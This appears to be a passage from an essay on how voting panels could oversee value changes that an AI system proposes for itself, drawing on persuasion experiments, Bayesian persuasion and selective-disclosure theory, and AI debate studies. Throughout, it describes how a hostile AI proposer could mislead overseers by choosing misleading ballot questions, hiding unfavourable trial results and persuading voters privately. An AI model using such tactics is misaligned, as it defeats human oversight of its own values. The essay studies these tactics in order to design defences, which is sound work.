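A proposer's record can also make a later mistake more persuasive. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser's accuracy in the first four discussions gave it a good or bad record, and the fifth was the main test.

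In one experiment, nobody told participants whether the first four answers were right, and they felt unsure about the fifth question. On that question, an AI that had been right four times persuaded them 90% of the time, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded them 89% of the time. Whether the AI was arguing for the truth made no difference. Without outside feedback, people apparently learned nothing useful about which AI to trust.

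In a harder test from another experiment, the AI always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, which was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The table shows how often the AI changed their minds.

| Record over four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

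Feedback protected people from an adviser with a bad record. But when feedback had confirmed that the AI was reliable, two thirds of participants abandoned a correct answer they had been nearly sure of. The two figures without feedback don't differ significantly. Showing the wrong answer as a hint, with no argument, persuaded far fewer participants, between 6% and 25% depending on the record and feedback.

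These figures can't be converted directly into votes. Jones and colleagues gave each participant a different final question, so their results don't show how accurately many people would answer the same one. Their AI was also explicitly allowed to produce false information, which an honest proposer would not do. Still, a proposer that had already made several successful changes would probably be very persuasive even if its next proposal were bad.

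In the first discussions of two experiments, before the AI had any record, arguing for the truth did help on questions people felt sure about. The AI persuaded 84% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. This advantage disappeared on the questions people felt least sure about. Choosing questions and arguing for answers can therefore reinforce each other, because people may no longer be able to tell a good case from a bad one when a proposer submits changes on unfamiliar subjects.

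Studies of political persuasion also suggest that people respond to information without checking much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model rate 466,769 claims from their conversations, and human fact-checkers validated a sample of the ratings. About 81% of the claims were accurate. In the conditions they found most persuasive, opinions moved by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Limiting the AI's output reduced its claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and brought its persuasiveness down to human levels. An organiser could cap the length of the proposer's case, which would also make it easier to check.

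### From facts to values

The main experiments on false approvals use questions with known answers so that researchers can count the errors. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a paid quiz that used verifiable questions for this reason. It is much less certain whether people would be misled as easily about an AI's values.

There are good reasons to expect smaller effects. Most people know little about surgery or Lojban, but they have years of experience with being helped, advised and overruled. They may accept that an AI knows more about medicine without accepting that it knows better whether an adult should be allowed to exhaust herself. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI changed people's minds less often when they had felt confident (42% of the final discussions) than when they had felt unsure (84%). A real panel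 could also have weeks to think, while Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes.

However, a vote on a value change lacks some of the protections that a vote on a factual question has. Nobody can tell the panel after each vote whether it chose correctly, and without such feedback people trusted a consistently wrong adviser as much as a reliable one. Many value changes also depend on facts that voters can't easily check. Someone with sound views about personal freedom could still approve the welfare change if she wrongly believed that the assistant would delay only one request in a thousand.

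The few experiments on moral judgements give mixed evidence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Discussing four other scenarios with a neutral chatbot produced no change. The effects were large, but the sample was small and the participants' views on punishment did not change.

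*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, reports less lasting effects. Advice from a robot shifted people's choices about as much as advice from a human did, but they often returned towards their original preferences after receiving different advice. Whether people hear different advice may matter more than whether the question is about facts or values. People who hear only the proposer's case get no advice that might move them back, which is one reason researchers also test debate between two AI systems.

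A change in moral judgement also isn't necessarily a mistake, since the person may have learned something. Neither study of moral advice measured false approvals, so neither gives a figure for voter accuracy that we could use in the jury theorem.

One-sided cases probably do lead people to approve some bad value changes, but the 65% and 70% from the reading task are poor estimates of how often. Much smaller effects could still decide a vote. Hackenburg and colleagues measured average agreement rather than votes, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a persuasive case led ten voters in a hundred to switch to approving a bad change, lowering voters' accuracy from 0.55 to 0.45. The chance that a panel of 101 rejects the change would fall from 84% to 16%.

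An organiser can use planted changes with an agreed answer to measure the effect of her own proposer's cases, even on questions about values. She could randomly assign people to read a neutral description of the change, either alone or with the proposer's case for it. With 385 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about seven percentage points. The proposer should prepare these cases exactly as it prepares real ones, with the same number of drafts, because a single hasty draft would make it look less persuasive than it is.

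She should run the test on good changes as well as bad ones. If the case raises accuracy on good changes from 0.6 to 0.8 but lowers it on bad ones from 0.6 to 0.3, voters approve more of both and are worse at telling them apart. She would then have reason to give the panel only the neutral description.

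## Ask whether voters can allow for the proposer's motives

Voters who know that the proposer picked the question and wrote the case can discount both, as people already do with advertisements and lawyers' closing speeches. If they do this well enough, a proposer gains little from writing twenty drafts or choosing its ballot carefully, and most of the concerns raised so far disappear.

### A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing

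In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how far an interested party can move someone who allows perfectly for that party's motives. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result. Without an investigation, she would acquit everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent.

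If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation implicates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an implicated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in such cases, though the prosecutor could also make guilt slightly more likely than innocence by implicating slightly fewer innocent people. She therefore convicts 60 people while knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

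She is still right 70% of the time, since she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. She would be right just as often if she acquitted everyone. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a fully revealing investigation would give him, but she is no less accurate than she would be without him.

The same holds for any voter who knows the proposer's strategy and reasons by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the submitted changes is good, and that after reading message *m* she believes the change is good with probability $q_m$. If she votes for the likelier answer, her overall accuracy is

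$$\sum_m \Pr(m)\,\max(q_m,\,1-q_m)\;\ge\;\max(\pi,\,1-\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

The first inequality holds because she could always ignore the message and vote for whichever answer was more likely beforehand. For the judge, the sum is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The argument also holds for selected questions, provided that she knows how the proposer selects them and adjusts $\pi$ accordingly.

A voter's overall accuracy can therefore fall below one half only if she is mistaken about the ballot or the proposer's strategy, or fails to reason from what she knows. If the judge believed that investigations implicate only the guilty, the prosecutor could order one that implicates everybody. The judge would then convict all 100 defendants and be right in 30 cases.

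Voters who allow perfectly for the proposer's motives will still get some questions wrong. The judge is wrong about every innocent defendant whom the investigation implicates, and a thousand judges reading the same report would be too. But if all the voters read the same report and reason as she does, they can't be wrong on more than half of the ballot.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would win the prosecutor more convictions from a judge like this, so an AI could not get more than 60, however eloquent it was.

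### When each voter gains and the majority loses

This guarantee holds for each voter individually, but it can fail for a majority. In *Social Media and Democracy*, Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman (2022) consider a social media platform that wants option A to win an election and sends each voter a private message. A and B are equally likely to be the better option. Each voter has her own evidence, which is right 55% of the time, and knows the platform's rule for choosing messages.

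If A is better, the platform tells everyone so. If B is better, it tells the truth to 30% of voters and tells the other 70% that A is better. A voter whose own evidence favoured B, but who is told that A is better, calculates a 54% probability that A is better. Everyone therefore votes for the option they are told is better, and A wins whether or not it is better. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

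| | One voter | Majority of a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 55 | nearly 100 |
| Private messages | 65 | 50 |
| The same message to everyone | 65 | 65 |

The messages make each voter more accurate but the majority much less accurate. Without them, the majority is almost certain to be right because it combines the voters' separate pieces of evidence, but the messages lead every voter to set her own evidence aside. Sending everyone the same message prevents the worst result, but voters still don't use their own evidence. This is a good reason to record panellists' judgements before they read the proposer's case.

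The majority's overall accuracy can even fall below one half. Suppose 40% of submitted changes are good and voters have no evidence of their own. An AI proposer talks to each voter separately, making a favourable case to every voter when the change is good and to 65% of voters when it is bad. A voter who hears the favourable case believes the change is good with probability 51%, so she approves it. Each voter reasons correctly and is right 61% of the time, but a large majority approves every change and is right only 40% of the time. The organiser can prevent this by giving all the voters the same text and not letting the AI talk to them privately.

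Gradwohl and colleagues also find that no scheme of this kind lets the platform decide the result if voters' own evidence is right more than about 71% of the time.

An interested party can also exploit disagreement among voters. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) assumes that a politician designs a public test of a proposal, that everyone starts with the same beliefs and sees the result, and that voters use Bayes' rule. In one example, the proposal will benefit one of three voters by 1.1 and harm each of the others by 1. Nobody knows who will benefit, so each voter expects to lose 0.3 on average and would vote no. The politician runs a test that identifies one of the two losers. The other two voters now each have an even chance of being the winner, and so an expected gain of 0.05, and they pass the proposal. It passes whichever loser the test identifies, so before the test each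 voter expects to lose 0.3 from a proposal that they would have rejected without it.

More generally, Alonso and Câmara show that under simple majority rule, a majority of voters never gains on average from the politician's test, and may lose. If approval must be unanimous, nobody loses on average. Voters would do better if they could promise to reject any proposal that has not been through a fully informative test, but once a fairly good result arrives, a majority wants to approve and breaks the promise. An organiser can enforce the promise by keeping a change off the ballot until an agreed trial is complete.

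An AI proposer resembles an expert with private knowledge more than a politician who learns the result along with everyone else. Schnakenberg (2015), in *Expert advice to a voting body*, shows that such an expert can lower every voter's expected payoff. This is possible under any voting rule that allows preference cycles, in which the group prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In *The downsides of information transmission and voting*, the expert's statements are "cheap talk", meaning that she can make them without penalty and voters can't verify them. She may still win a vote when most voters would do better with no information.

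A panel that applies one shared standard is much safer from this. If all three voters in the example asked whether the proposal was good for the group as a whole, they would all reject it, because the group would lose 0.9 in total. Stating the standard on the ballot therefore helps protect the panel as well as keeping the tally meaningful.

It may not be enough, though. In Alonso and Câmara's second example, the voters would all agree if they knew the facts, and differ only in how heavily they weigh the possible harms. The politician can still assemble a different majority for each test result. Panellists could agree that the welfare change is bad if the assistant often delays harmless plans, and worse if it also hides the delay, but disagree about how much worse. A trial could then win approval whatever its result, if one result partly reassured some panellists about the delays and the other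 partly reassured others about the hiding.

### Whether people allow for selected evidence

So far the voters have all known how the evidence reached them. A real proposer may not have to report everything, and *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) analyses that case. The sender can run extra experiments in private, and the receiver learns about one only if the sender discloses its result. A naive receiver forms her belief from the disclosed results alone.

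Suppose that 40% of submitted changes are good, and that a trial of the changed assistant goes well for 80% of good changes and 40% of bad ones. If the proposer runs a single trial and has to report it, a change with a favourable result has a 57% chance of being good. If the proposer runs five trials and reports only one that went well, the chance is 42%, because at least one of five trials goes well for 92% of bad changes. The table shows voters' overall accuracy in percent.

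| | Takes the report at face value | Knows about the five trials |
|---|---|---|
| One trial, always reported | 68 | – |
| Five trials, one favourable result reported | 45 | 60 |

The naive voter now does worse than a coin toss, although everything she read was true. A suspicious voter should reject the change if she believes there were three or more trials, even if she doesn't know the exact number. This protects her from the proposer, but she also rejects every good change because she still lacks the information an honest report would have contained.

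Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give a similar example with averages. One observation in five is 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. Someone who averages whatever she sees would estimate 6.5 from a display with equal numbers of both, and 9 if a lone proposer showed her only the 9s.

People in experiments fall between the naive voter and the perfect one. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), some participants chose whether to disclose private information to others. These senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback, which a panel voting on value changes would rarely get.

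*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* studies senders who can disclose two attributes instead of one, which is closer to a proposal with many consequences. These senders expected more suspicion about an attribute they left out, particularly if they disclosed only the other one, so they revealed more bad news. The receivers did not become more suspicious. Someone who reads a detailed account of the welfare change's benefits to tired users might likewise fail to ask why it contains nothing about mistaken delays.

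In Farina, Fréchette and colleagues' *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), senders choose what to show from a pool of verifiable evidence, and the results match the theory's main qualitative predictions. Cao and Sun conclude from this experiment and the one by Jin and colleagues that people correct for selection, but too little.

That may be true on average but describe few individuals. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) discusses an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, in which a participant and five computer players tried to guess an unknown quantity from the average of six signals. Most participants either ignored selection completely or allowed for it completely, and no sizeable group fell in between.

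The result of a vote then depends on whether more people ignore selection or allow for it. Suppose a proposer runs five trials of a bad change and shows voters only the one favourable result. People who ignore selection approve the change, and everyone else rejects it. If 55% of the population ignores selection, a panel of 101 approves the change 84% of the time. If a reminder lowers that share to 45%, the panel approves it only 16% of the time. *Mislearning from Censored Data* argues that clear reminders of selection should make neglect less common. This is a conjecture, but an organiser who knows the number of trials can easily print "the proposer ran five trials and chose this one" above the result.

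These experiments mostly involve simple games with stated rules, and none concerns an AI's values. A proposer's case is harder to discount than a number, because readers don't know what a typical case for a bad change looks like. Recchia and colleagues' participants also got little protection from knowing that an AI was sometimes wrong. Ideal voters would be hard to fool, as the objection says, but I would not rely on a real panel to discount a proposer's case unaided.

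### Reversing the majority

If a majority is wrong more often than chance, doing the opposite of its vote would be right more often than chance. In the earlier example where the more popular changes were mostly bad, a panel of 101 approved 84% of good changes and 99.9% of bad ones. With equal numbers of each on the ballot, the panel would be right about 42% of the time, and an organiser who reversed every result would be right about 58% of the time.

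The organiser can know this only if she has measured how the panel does on that ballot, and the measurement stops being valid once the proposer learns what she is doing. On the list of 50 good and 50 bad changes, the majority judges 40 of each correctly. Under ordinary voting, a hostile proposer can get only ten bad changes approved, the ones that look good. If the organiser reverses the results, the proposer can instead get the 40 bad changes that look bad approved. Voting is useful because most bad changes look bad, and for the same reason reversal gives a hostile proposer four times as many bad changes it can get approved. Reversal would also make the result wrong 80% of the time on a random selection from the list.

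Keeping the reversal secret doesn't solve this. Suppose the organiser reverses each result with probability *r*. A bad change that looks good then passes with probability 1 − *r*, and one that looks bad passes with probability *r*. The proposer can submit whichever kind is more likely to pass, so the organiser's best choice is *r* = ½, which makes the outcome a coin toss regardless of the votes.

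A more selective rule would reverse only the results on misleading questions, but neither the voters nor the organiser can identify these questions. Voters also can't assume that a manipulative message favours what its sender wants. In another of Gradwohl and colleagues' schemes, the platform still gets A elected every time, although its false messages favour B more often than A. It sends a message for B 47% of the time when A is better, and a message for A 43% of the time when B is better. The messages for B are too weak to change the minds of voters whose own evidence favours A, while those for A are just strong enough to persuade voters whose own evidence favours B. Doing the opposite of what a message recommends would mean going against the evidence, because each message is still slightly more likely to be true than false.

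### Assuming the worst about whatever is missing

Sceptical reading is a better response, and in some conditions it works completely. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981. Suppose the proposer knows what percentage of harmless requests the changed assistant would delay and can prove it with test records. The figure is a whole number from 0 to 10. If voters treat silence as meaning 10%, a proposer with any lower figure does better to reveal it. Only a proposer whose figure is 10% has no reason to speak, and voters already assume that figure, so they learn the truth in every case without compelling disclosure.

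A milder suspicion would be enough at first if voters kept adjusting it. If they assumed that silent proposers had an average figure of 5%, every proposer with a lower figure would reveal it. Those who stayed silent would then have figures of 5% to 10%, so voters should raise their estimate, and more proposers would reveal theirs. Each step requires voters to think about who has stayed silent and why, which many of Jin and colleagues' receivers did not do enough.

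The organiser can spare voters this reasoning. She could publish a list of facts that every proposal must include, such as the share of requests delayed, the number of trials and the number of drafts. If the proposer leaves one blank or can't prove its answer, she prints the worst possible value on the ballot. A proposer that doesn't know a figure then has a strong reason to find out.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that their conclusions about the prosecutor still hold if he can conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports. She then knows that a result exists, so she can infer something from his not reporting it.

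If voters don't know how much evidence exists, it is harder for them to draw conclusions from what the proposer leaves out. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers a receiver who can't tell whether the sender omitted data or how much data it had. The sender's best strategy is roughly to claim that the state of affairs is better than it is and disclose data that looks like what that better state would produce. A proposer with 10,000 test conversations could pick 500 in which delays are rare, and they would look like an ordinary sample with a few failures. This strategy works less well when outcomes that are common in one state are rare in another, because such data is harder to imitate. The organiser could avoid the problem by choosing the test requests herself and keeping all the results.

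Scepticism about omissions works less well on the parts of the welfare proposal that nobody can verify. The proposer can use records to prove how often the assistant delays a plan, but not that delaying an adult's plan for her own good is acceptable. Voters also can't draw conclusions from the omission of a consideration that never occurred to them, and a more capable AI may know of several such considerations.

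### Refusing to be persuaded

Voters could refuse to let any argument they can't check change their minds. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, defends this habit. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and finding it obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other unorthodox authors who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. They could not all be right, so he concluded that his sense of being convinced was no guide in that field and went back to trusting professional historians.

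The essay justifies this by Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence of its truth, and the reader should keep her prior opinion. That condition nearly holds when the proposer picks the best of twenty drafts, as in the earlier example, but if the proposer has only one draft, ignoring a convincing case would discard useful information.

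An organiser can test this with a method that Alexander found by accident. She asks the AI to argue for the welfare change and, separately, for a change in the opposite direction, then shows each argument to a different group. If both groups are equally convinced, she has good reason to tell the panel to give the AI's eloquence no weight.

Voters who keep their prior opinions can still approve bad changes when the proposer chooses the ballot. The ten bad changes that look good do so without any argument, so panellists who ignored every argument would approve all ten. Someone who already pictures the addict, for example, will favour the welfare change before reading the case for it. A protective rule has to favour the existing values over the voter's prior opinion, so that a panellist votes no unless she can check the reasons for a change.

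That version blocks many good changes. Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are good, and panellists can check the reasons for only 30 of the good ones. If they approve those 30 and reject everything else, they make no false approvals and 50 false rejections. Approving everything would produce 20 false approvals, so the strict rule is better only if a false approval is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a false rejection. This seems plausible for a change that makes the AI harder to correct, but much less so for a routine repair that the organiser could easily undo.

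The strict rule also counts most against the proposals for which a more capable AI would be most useful, those that are right for reasons people can't yet follow. Alexander concedes something similar when he writes that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

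## Change who chooses the questions and let someone answer the case

The organiser can take some power away from the proposer instead of asking voters to resist its arguments. She can change how questions reach the ballot and have somebody answer the proposer's case.

### Drawing the ballot by lot

In the earlier example, a proposer with 1,000 draft changes could fill all 20 places on the ballot with the 20 misleading ones. If the organiser instead picks the 20 questions at random from all 1,000 drafts, the chance that no misleading question appears is about two in three. This works only if the proposer hands over its complete list before the draw and cannot withdraw anything afterwards.

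A lottery also discards the proposer's knowledge of which changes matter. If the proposer has found a dangerous fault in itself, the repair has only a 2% chance of reaching the ballot. As a compromise, the proposer could fill five places and the organiser could draw the other 15. A hostile proposer would then get about five misleading questions onto the ballot instead of 20, and an urgent repair could still go to a vote. The organiser could also compare the two groups of questions. If a slower panel disagrees with the voters much more often on the proposer's picks than on the drawn questions, the proposer is probably selecting questions that people get wrong, though an honest proposer that disagrees with the voters would produce the same pattern.

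A proposer can skew the draw by adding near-duplicates to the list. Suppose the list contains 70 unrelated changes and 30 slightly different versions of the welfare change. A draw of ten will include at least one version 98% of the time, compared with 14% if the proposer had written only one. The organiser therefore has to merge near-duplicates before the draw, and somebody must judge what counts as a duplicate.

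Candidates missing from the list are harder to deal with. A proposer might never suggest a restriction on its own behaviour. The developer can log everything the proposer writes, but not the changes it considers and drops without writing them down. The developer's staff or a second AI could write the list instead, but it would then lack any changes that only the proposer would have thought of.

### Publishing what the proposer held back

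If the proposer still controls the ballot, the organiser can publish the candidates the proposer left off. From the earlier list of 100, the hostile proposer submitted only the ten bad changes that look good. The published list would include 40 good changes that most people like, and readers would want to know why the proposer had left them out.

To avoid suspicion, it could submit those 40 as well, which would make it look like the well-meaning filter. Publication would have done some good, because the voters would now approve 40 good changes, but they would still approve all ten bad ones.

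Readers could also get a good unused change onto the ballot, for instance if any change that 200 people ask for is added. However, the good changes left unused mostly look bad at first sight, so few people will ask for them. Reading 980 candidates at ten minutes each would take more than 160 hours, and a proposer could hide a change by adding hundreds of dull ones. Some candidates might also describe weaknesses in the AI that outsiders could exploit, so the organiser would have to show those only to a small group of trusted reviewers.

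### Adding questions from outside

If the public or a rival AI can add questions, the proposer can't keep a subject off the ballot. Someone could add the restriction that the proposer never suggested, or propose going back to an earlier rule.

Adding questions doesn't remove the bad ones, though. If the AI proposes ten bad changes that look good, voters will approve all ten whether the ballot contains ten other questions or 90. Assuming the majority is right about the others, its error rate is 50% with ten other questions and 10% with 90, but the same ten bad changes pass. An organiser who looked only at the error rate would think she had solved most of the problem.

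An addition is more useful if it competes with the proposer's change. For example, a rival might suggest that the assistant delay exhausting work only for users who have asked for such delays. Panellists who picture the addict could then help him without approving delays for everyone else. A rival AI is more likely than the public to find such an alternative, but if its developer trained it the same way as the proposer, it may overlook the same things. The public is more varied, but organised groups can flood an open list, so somebody has to moderate it. The moderator then has some of the power that the organiser took from the proposer.

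### When the public wrote the statements

Anthropic's 2023 public-input exercise illustrates how much selection remains when participants supply the statements. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults for rules to train a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

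In pilots without examples, confused participants proposed things that were out of scope, so the organisers supplied 21 example statements. Seven of these came directly from principles in Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference to the result, because mainly the first few voters would have seen them.

Moderation probably mattered more. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria the two organisations had chosen beforehand. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, but also statements it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. One removed statement was that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do at the time. For an AI agent that can send emails, the same statement would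 raise a serious question about values.

The organisers then sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes and scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 85% of each group agreed, the statement would score 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The organisers had set that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. If Anthropic's had contained more ideas, the cut-off would have been lower and more of the public's statements would have been included.

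Multiplying the shares protects a minority from rules it strongly opposes, but it also removes divisive questions. The statements that failed included one putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The welfare proposal involves a similar trade-off, so it might well have failed too.

Participants raised matters that the company had not emphasised, such as accessibility for people with disabilities, and the two constitutions shared only about half of their ideas. These differences are the best argument for an open list. The exercise couldn't measure how accurate the participants were, because the organisers asked them what they wanted and had no independent standard for the answers.

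### What has followed

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 did not come from a similar process. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list several Claude models as co-authors of *Claude's Constitution* and thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* criticises the document for neither mentioning the 2023 exercise nor using its lessons.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different kind of exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. OpenAI chose the prompts in advance and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. An AI model also ranked the answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

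A reasoning model then looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought the AI's rankings closer to the participants'. This is similar to a proposer that filters for likely approval, except that nobody voted on the results. OpenAI's researchers drafted further changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some of the proposals and rejected or postponed others. The participants never saw the final proposals, so they could not object if the model or the researchers had misread their views. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in public feedback of this kind.

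So neither company has tested a vote in which outsiders control the questions and an AI argues for the changes. There is more evidence about what happens when someone answers an AI's case.

### A debate between two AIs

Proponents of debate hope that a false claim is harder to defend when a capable opponent is looking for the flaw. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 human judgments on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft.

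Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements, for instance that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research into them. About half the participants started with the false general belief, which made them likely to choose the false specific statement too.

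Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which each had three turns of up to 100 words. Others talked to a single copy and could ask it questions. It argued for one of the statements, which was true in some sessions and false in others. Everyone answered again afterwards. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided case | 51.3 | 48.8 |
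| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Debate, people with the true general belief | 61.7 | 70.2 |
| Debate, people with the false general belief | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1 | 62.5 |
| Debate, majority of three, mostly with the false belief | 19.4 | 41.7 |

Debate led 21% of participants to switch from a wrong answer to the right one and 4% to switch the other way. After a one-sided case, switches in the two directions were about equally common, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. After a debate, confidence was a better guide to whether an answer was right. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the question, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with at least 85% confidence.

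People with the true general belief also became more accurate, so a drift back towards chance can't fully explain the gains among participants who started well below it. Drift alone should have made people with the true belief less accurate. The direct comparison between debates and one-sided cases is weaker evidence. Only 92 people read the debates and 80 heard the one-sided cases, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 points. The evidence for debate comes mainly from the improvement within the debate group.

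The result is more worrying for people with the false general belief, whose accuracy more than doubled with debate but probably stayed below one half. With 45 people, the margin of error is again about 15 points, so their true accuracy could be somewhat above one half. If it was 44%, the questions were still misleading for people like them, and the majority of a large panel of them would usually be wrong.

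Carro and colleagues afterwards formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 62.5% of the groups, close to the 61% that the jury theorem predicts for three independent voters who are each right 57.6% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. In a separate condition, participants read the debate and then discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, so discussion did not improve accuracy, at least when it was this short.

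Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but most of the other models showed no clear gain and some got worse. A debate that helps people may therefore not help an AI panel that replaces them.

Some features of the experiment make it easier than a vote on a value change. The researchers assigned the statements, so the results describe typical false claims, not the most misleading ones a proposer could find. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. Every question had a factual answer, and no real group of three voted together. If a proposer searched 1,000 changes for those that survive a debate, accuracy could be much lower than 57.6%.

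### People with strong beliefs

Most of Carro and colleagues' participants knew little about the topics, but people often have firm opinions about values. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19, a topic on which people already disagreed strongly. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, who judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 one-sided sessions. The AI systems cited evidence, and participants could question them.

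Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with a one-sided case. The second average hides a large difference, because the single adviser argued for the right answer in about half of the sessions and for the wrong one in the others. Combining Rahman and colleagues' figures for the two kinds of session gives these percentages:

| | Right before | Right after |
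|---|---|---|
| One-sided case for the right answer | 62 | 84 |
| One-sided case for the wrong answer | 61 | 37 |
| Debate | 63 | 70 |

A proposer that argues for all its changes would be on the right side only when a change is good. With these figures, a voter would approve 84% of good changes and 63% of bad ones, so her approval would be only weak evidence that a change is good. Rahman and colleagues' figures don't separate debates about true claims from those about false ones. If accuracy was about 70% on both, voters would approve about 70% of good changes and 30% of bad ones after a debate, and their approval would be much stronger evidence.

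That comparison also shows the main drawback of an opposing case. Each voter would reject 30% of good changes, up from 16%. A majority vote would usually correct these mistakes if they were independent, but a persuasive opponent could mislead most of the panel about the same good change.

Debate helped both groups. People with mainstream beliefs finished 15 points higher after debates than after one-sided cases. Sceptics finished only about five points higher, partly because they had also improved after one-sided cases, and that difference could easily be due to chance. An opposing case may therefore not help everyone on a divided panel equally.

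### When a critic is useful

An opponent who must always attack will also attack good changes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided this by letting the critic agree. One AI solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic chose whether to agree, and a weaker AI judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with one in which the judge heard only the first AI.

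The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models tested. In those three, the judge gained between 7 and 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The gain came mostly from judges accepting wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic made no difference in the other two combinations.

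Elasky and colleagues found that a critic was useful only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In one of the unsuccessful combinations, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in at least 67% of them without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. With a critic, the judge started to summarise what the critic said and stopped working on the problem.

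This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations, and it may not carry over to people or to questions about values. It does suggest an easy test. Before the vote, the organiser can give the critic a set of planted changes and compare its verdicts with those of ordinary panellists. If the critic is no better than they are, its objections will probably add little. The organiser should also give panellists what they need to check the critic's claims. If it objects that the changed assistant would delay one harmless request in 20, they need the trial records. The critic can only offer another argument about whether such a delay wrongs anyone.

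The first objection provided nearly all of the benefit. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of the judge's verdicts in the successful combinations and did not improve its overall score. A panel may therefore need to read only the proposer's case and one written reply, which would take far less time than a long exchange.

The choice of critic still matters. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics erred by agreeing with wrong solutions more than by inventing faults in correct ones. A copy of the proposer might overlook the same harm the proposer did. A system from another developer would be less likely to, though it may know less about the consequences of the change.

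Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the style of argument shifted verdicts within debates by an average of 8.6 percentage points, even with an opponent arguing the other side.

### Letting the opponent overturn some answers

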